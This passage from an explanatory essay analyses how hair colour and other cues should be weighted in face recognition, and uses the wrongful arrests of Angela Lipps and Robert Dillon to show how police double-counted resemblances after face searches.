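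If the face comparison contains no information about hair, the system can add the two log likelihood ratios, and the one for hair can depend on the time $t$ between the images. A simple assumption is that a person's earlier hair colour gradually becomes less informative:

$$s(t)=c+(s_0-c)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

With $s_0=0.999$, $c=0.34$ and an invented $\tau$ of 10 years, the likelihood ratios are:

| Time between images | $s$ | Match | Mismatch |
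|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 0.999 | 2.9 | 0.0015 |
| 1 year | 0.94 | 2.8 | 0.10 |
| 5 years | 0.74 | 2.2 | 0.39 |
| 10 years | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| 20 years | 0.43 | 1.3 | 0.86 |

Removing hair is the same as putting 1 in every cell of the last two columns. This loses little evidence when the images were taken 20 years apart, but when they were taken one minute apart, it discards nearly conclusive evidence that they show different people. A network that has learned to ignore hair can't recover that evidence for images taken close together. If hair is kept as a separate cue, its weight can range from almost none to large, depending on the comparison.

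Oh and colleagues combined a face recogniser with 17 other cues from the head, body, clothing and background, then searched for the best weight on the face recogniser in each of four tests to see how it changed.

| Photographs compared | Head cue alone | Face recogniser alone | Best weight on face | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often from the same event | 83.9% | 68.5% | 0.60 | 93.4% |
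| Mostly from different albums | 77.9% | 66.9% | 1.05 | 90.0% |
| Older against newer | 70.4% | 64.2% | 1.00 | 85.9% |
| Different days or changed looks | 40.7% | 60.5% | 1.50 | 70.6% |

The head cue, which includes hair, lost more than half its accuracy, while the face recogniser lost only 8 points. The fall is probably larger than it looks, because the last test had 65 people to choose from and the first had 366. In the last test, combining the cues without adjusting the weights gave 51.0%, worse than the face recogniser alone. Oh and colleagues recommend a weight of about 1.5 when the amount of change is unknown. The weights also cover clothing and background, so they don't give a figure for hair alone, but they show that a fixed weight can make useful cues reduce accuracy.

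Separate cues can be especially useful in poor images. The face recogniser produced no result for about 17% of the pictures, including some of people facing away, while the head cue still worked. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (2019) describes a study in which soft traits helped most when people were far from the camera.

A system can also limit its use of hair colour to people whose colour is distinctive. Marcialis, Roli and Muntoni (2009) describe such an algorithm in *Group-specific face verification using soft biometrics*. Using hair colour reduced false rejections of these people without significantly affecting false acceptances, and results for everyone else stayed the same. This fits the earlier calculation that a match on a rare colour is much stronger evidence than a match on a common one. A red-haired woman who dyes her hair brown would presumably lose this advantage.

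The main technical difficulty is that adding a separate hair score counts the same evidence twice if the face network already uses hair. *Facial Soft Biometrics for Recognition in the Wild* (2022) describes a test with 263 people in which height improved a face recogniser but gender and ethnicity didn't, apparently because they came from the same facial features the recogniser already used.

Developers can avoid this without retraining if they know how much weight the network already gives hair. For example, if different hair lowers the network's log likelihood ratio by 3 relative to matching hair, but should lower it by only 1.1, the system can add 1.9 whenever the hair differs. This correction works only if the network's shift is similar for most pairs and another program can identify hair colour reliably.

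The system also needs the dates of both photographs, and dates don't show whether someone is in disguise. As the last section showed, the right weight for hair colour is much lower where nearly everyone has black hair, so a single weight will be wrong for some populations. Setting a different weight for each population would require sorting people by population first, which many operators would have good reason not to do.

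## Hair as confirmation of a match the machine has already made

A person can also count hair twice, by treating a candidate's similar hair as confirmation when the face search may already have relied on it. A detective in Fargo, North Dakota, seems to have done this in 2025 with Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman from Tennessee, who then spent more than five months in jail.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

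In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area. According to InForum's *AI error jails innocent grandmother for months in Fargo fraud case* (2026), face recognition software pointed to Lipps. A Fargo detective then looked at her social media accounts and driving licence photograph, and wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect.

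InForum gives his grounds as "facial features, body type and hairstyle and color", but doesn't present these words as a quotation, so they may be a paraphrase. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, a later account of the same records, mentions hairstyle but not colour. InForum's version is fuller and closer to the police file, which makes it the better evidence that he cited hair colour.

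US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, although Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* notes that part of this time was also for unrelated probation violations. After her transfer to Fargo, her lawyer produced bank records that put her about 1,200 miles away at the time of the frauds. She left jail on Christmas Eve.

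In March 2026 Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said that police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the software on the photograph from a fake ID, and that Fargo's detectives had wrongly assumed the search included the surveillance pictures (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). Early reports had also assumed that the software searched for the woman in the surveillance video. Zibolski pointed out that the person who uses a fake ID may not be the person in its photograph.

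Zibolski first maintained that the charges rested on more than the software's match, but later admitted errors in the investigation. His interim successor told A&E that the investigation "could have been more complete" and that prosecutors might still refile the charges. Under the Fargo Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, officers are to submit all the images from an incident. This makes a search less likely to rest on an ID photograph alone, but a detective could still count the same resemblance twice.

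Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. She claims in her complaint that her features, build and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video. In their answer, the city and the detective deny violating her rights and say that investigators used face recognition alongside other methods. The city acknowledges that its police had no written policy or in-house training on face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. By early December it had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent Lipps from bringing it again (Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026)).

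### Why similar hair adds little after a search

A face search returns the people in its gallery who look most like the image. An innocent candidate will therefore usually resemble the person in the image, so a detective learns little from noticing the resemblance. The likelihood ratio for matching hair depends on the match rate among innocent people *whom the search returned*, which can be far higher than the rate among people in general.

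In the invented four-colour population, two strangers' hair matches 34% of the time, and the same person's hair matches 90% of the time. The table shows what happens if the search is more likely to return an innocent person whose hair matches. In the first three rows, the search finds the culprit equally often whether or not the culprit's hair has changed.

| How the search treats innocent people with matching hair | Innocent candidates whose hair matches | Likelihood ratio for a match |
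|---|---|---|
| No more likely to return them | 34% | 2.6 |
| 3 times as likely to return them | 61% | 1.5 |
| 10 times as likely to return them | 84% | 1.1 |
| Returns nobody else | 100% | 1.0 |

In the last row every candidate, guilty or innocent, has matching hair, so the match adds no further evidence. A model that ignores hair can still produce something like the second row, because people with similar faces more often share a hair colour.

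The same applies to the detective's other grounds. Suppose the odds that the candidate is the culprit are 1 to 10 after a search. A detective who treats the resemblances as new evidence might give the face a likelihood ratio of 10, the build 2 and the hair 2.6. Multiplying the odds by these ratios raises the probability from 9% to 84%. If the right ratios after a search are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1, the probability rises only to 17%. Build is the strongest remaining evidence in this example because a face search captures only a little of it, such as the fullness of the cheeks.

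The argument applies directly to the Fargo case if the photograph on the fake ID showed the fraudster. If it showed somebody else, the detective was comparing Lipps with a woman whose picture nobody had run through the software, and a resemblance would have been less predictable. But a fraudster has good reason to choose an ID photograph that looks like her, or to do her hair to match it, so similar hair would still be weak evidence. The photograph could even have been of Lipps, in which case the software matched it correctly but the police were wrong about who had used the ID.

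Differences keep more of their value as evidence than resemblances do. In the second row of the table, different hair has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which is still fairly strong evidence that the candidate is innocent. A trait the search could not have used, such as a tattoo on the arm, keeps its full value. Lipps claims in her complaint that her tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video. If they did, that difference should have counted for much more than the hair.

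### The line-up in Robert Dillon's case

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes the same argument about photo line-ups in a lawsuit for Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer photographed a computer screen showing the surveillance footage, and that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran pictures of this quality through a face search. A sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The figure is a similarity score, but it is easy to misread as a 93% probability that Dillon was the man.

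The restaurant's manager then looked at six photographs and picked out Dillon's, saying she was 100% sure. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

Police usually choose the fillers in a line-up for their resemblance to the suspect. A suspect found by a face search was himself chosen because he looks like the culprit. The ACLU argues that he will therefore almost always be the closest of the six people in the line-up to the witness's memory, and that if the software was wrong, a witness who picks him "merely repeats" its mistake.

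Suppose, using invented numbers, that the witness picks the suspect 60% of the time when he is guilty. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, the witness might pick him 10% of the time, which gives a pick a likelihood ratio of 6. If a search found the innocent suspect because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and the ratio would be only 1.5.

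The ACLU slightly overstates the point, because a pick would be worthless only if the witness relied only on what the search had used. The manager had seen the man several times and called him a regular customer, so she could have remembered something the poor pictures didn't show. The complaint also reports that witnesses picked the wrong person from a photo line-up in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States. These cases show that a line-up can fail to catch the software's error, but not how often witnesses reject an innocent candidate, since all of them ended in a wrongful arrest.

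Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, agrees that a search result is not enough for an arrest. He said that if anyone offered him one as probable cause, the standard of evidence US police need, he would probably throw them out of his office. "There better be a lot more that goes along with that," he added (Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*). His office has declined to comment on the lawsuit (WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026)). The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's face database, also said officers must establish probable cause independently.

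The police in Dillon's case could reply that they had more than the face search, because a witness had identified him. Requiring additional evidence therefore solves the problem only if that evidence is independent of the search. According to the complaint, Detroit and Indiana have a more precise rule, which forbids arrests based only on a face search followed by a line-up.

Choosing fillers who resemble the culprit's picture as closely as the suspect does would also help, because the suspect would no longer stand out and a pick would regain much of its value. Evidence unrelated to appearance is better still. Automatic cameras had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county around the day of the crime, and Lipps's bank records led to her release.

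### When a person can check a machine

A detective who reviews a machine's match is supposed to catch its mistakes. How well this works depends on whether the two tend to be wrong about the same pairs. Suppose a person and a model each separate genuine from impostor pairs with a $d'$ of 2, the measure used earlier for beards, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their scores within each kind of pair. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, averaging the two gives

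$$d'_{\text{combined}}=d'\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

Each of them alone makes errors on 16% of pairs when the threshold is midway between the two averages. The last two columns of the table cover only pairs the model has already accepted.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Errors after averaging | Model's false matches that the person also accepts | Likelihood ratio of the person's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
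| 0 | 8% | 16% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 39% | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 62% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 16% | 100% | 1.0 |

If the person and the model both give hair a lot of weight, a lookalike with the same hair will tend to fool both, so the person's agreement adds little evidence to the model's match. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two, the person catches only 38% of the model's false matches, although when working alone they would reject 84% of impostor pairs.

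Making models more like people makes an officer's agreement a weaker check on them. Some of the overlap between human and model criteria may be unintended, if training on faces makes networks sensitive to the features people rely on, as the Tel Aviv experiments suggest. Even when an officer and a model use different criteria, their errors may not be independent, since a blurred photograph can mislead both.

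Research on combining judgements suggests that the overlap is far from complete. Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested people and algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of faces. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The formula predicts this if examiners' errors correlate more with each other's than with the algorithm's. But the best algorithm was about as accurate as the better examiners, so some of the gain may come simply from its accuracy.

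The result doesn't apply directly to police searches. Phillips and colleagues had people and algorithms judge the same pairs separately, and then combined their answers. A detective sees only the candidates that the software has already selected, so the software's most convincing mistakes are overrepresented among them. If the correlation is high, few of these mistakes will look wrong to him.

The detective also knows the software's answer before looking. The ACLU's complaint calls excessive trust in such an answer "automation bias" and argues that a precise-looking score makes it worse. This problem is separate from double counting. Lipps may have resembled the woman in the video, in which case the resemblance added little evidence. But she claims she did not, and the detective may have seen a likeness because he expected one.

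A police force could reduce the second problem by having an examiner compare the suspect's picture with several candidates without knowing their scores or which one the software ranked first. The software would still have selected every candidate for resembling the suspect, so the examiner would also need to look for differences, and for cues the search could not have used.
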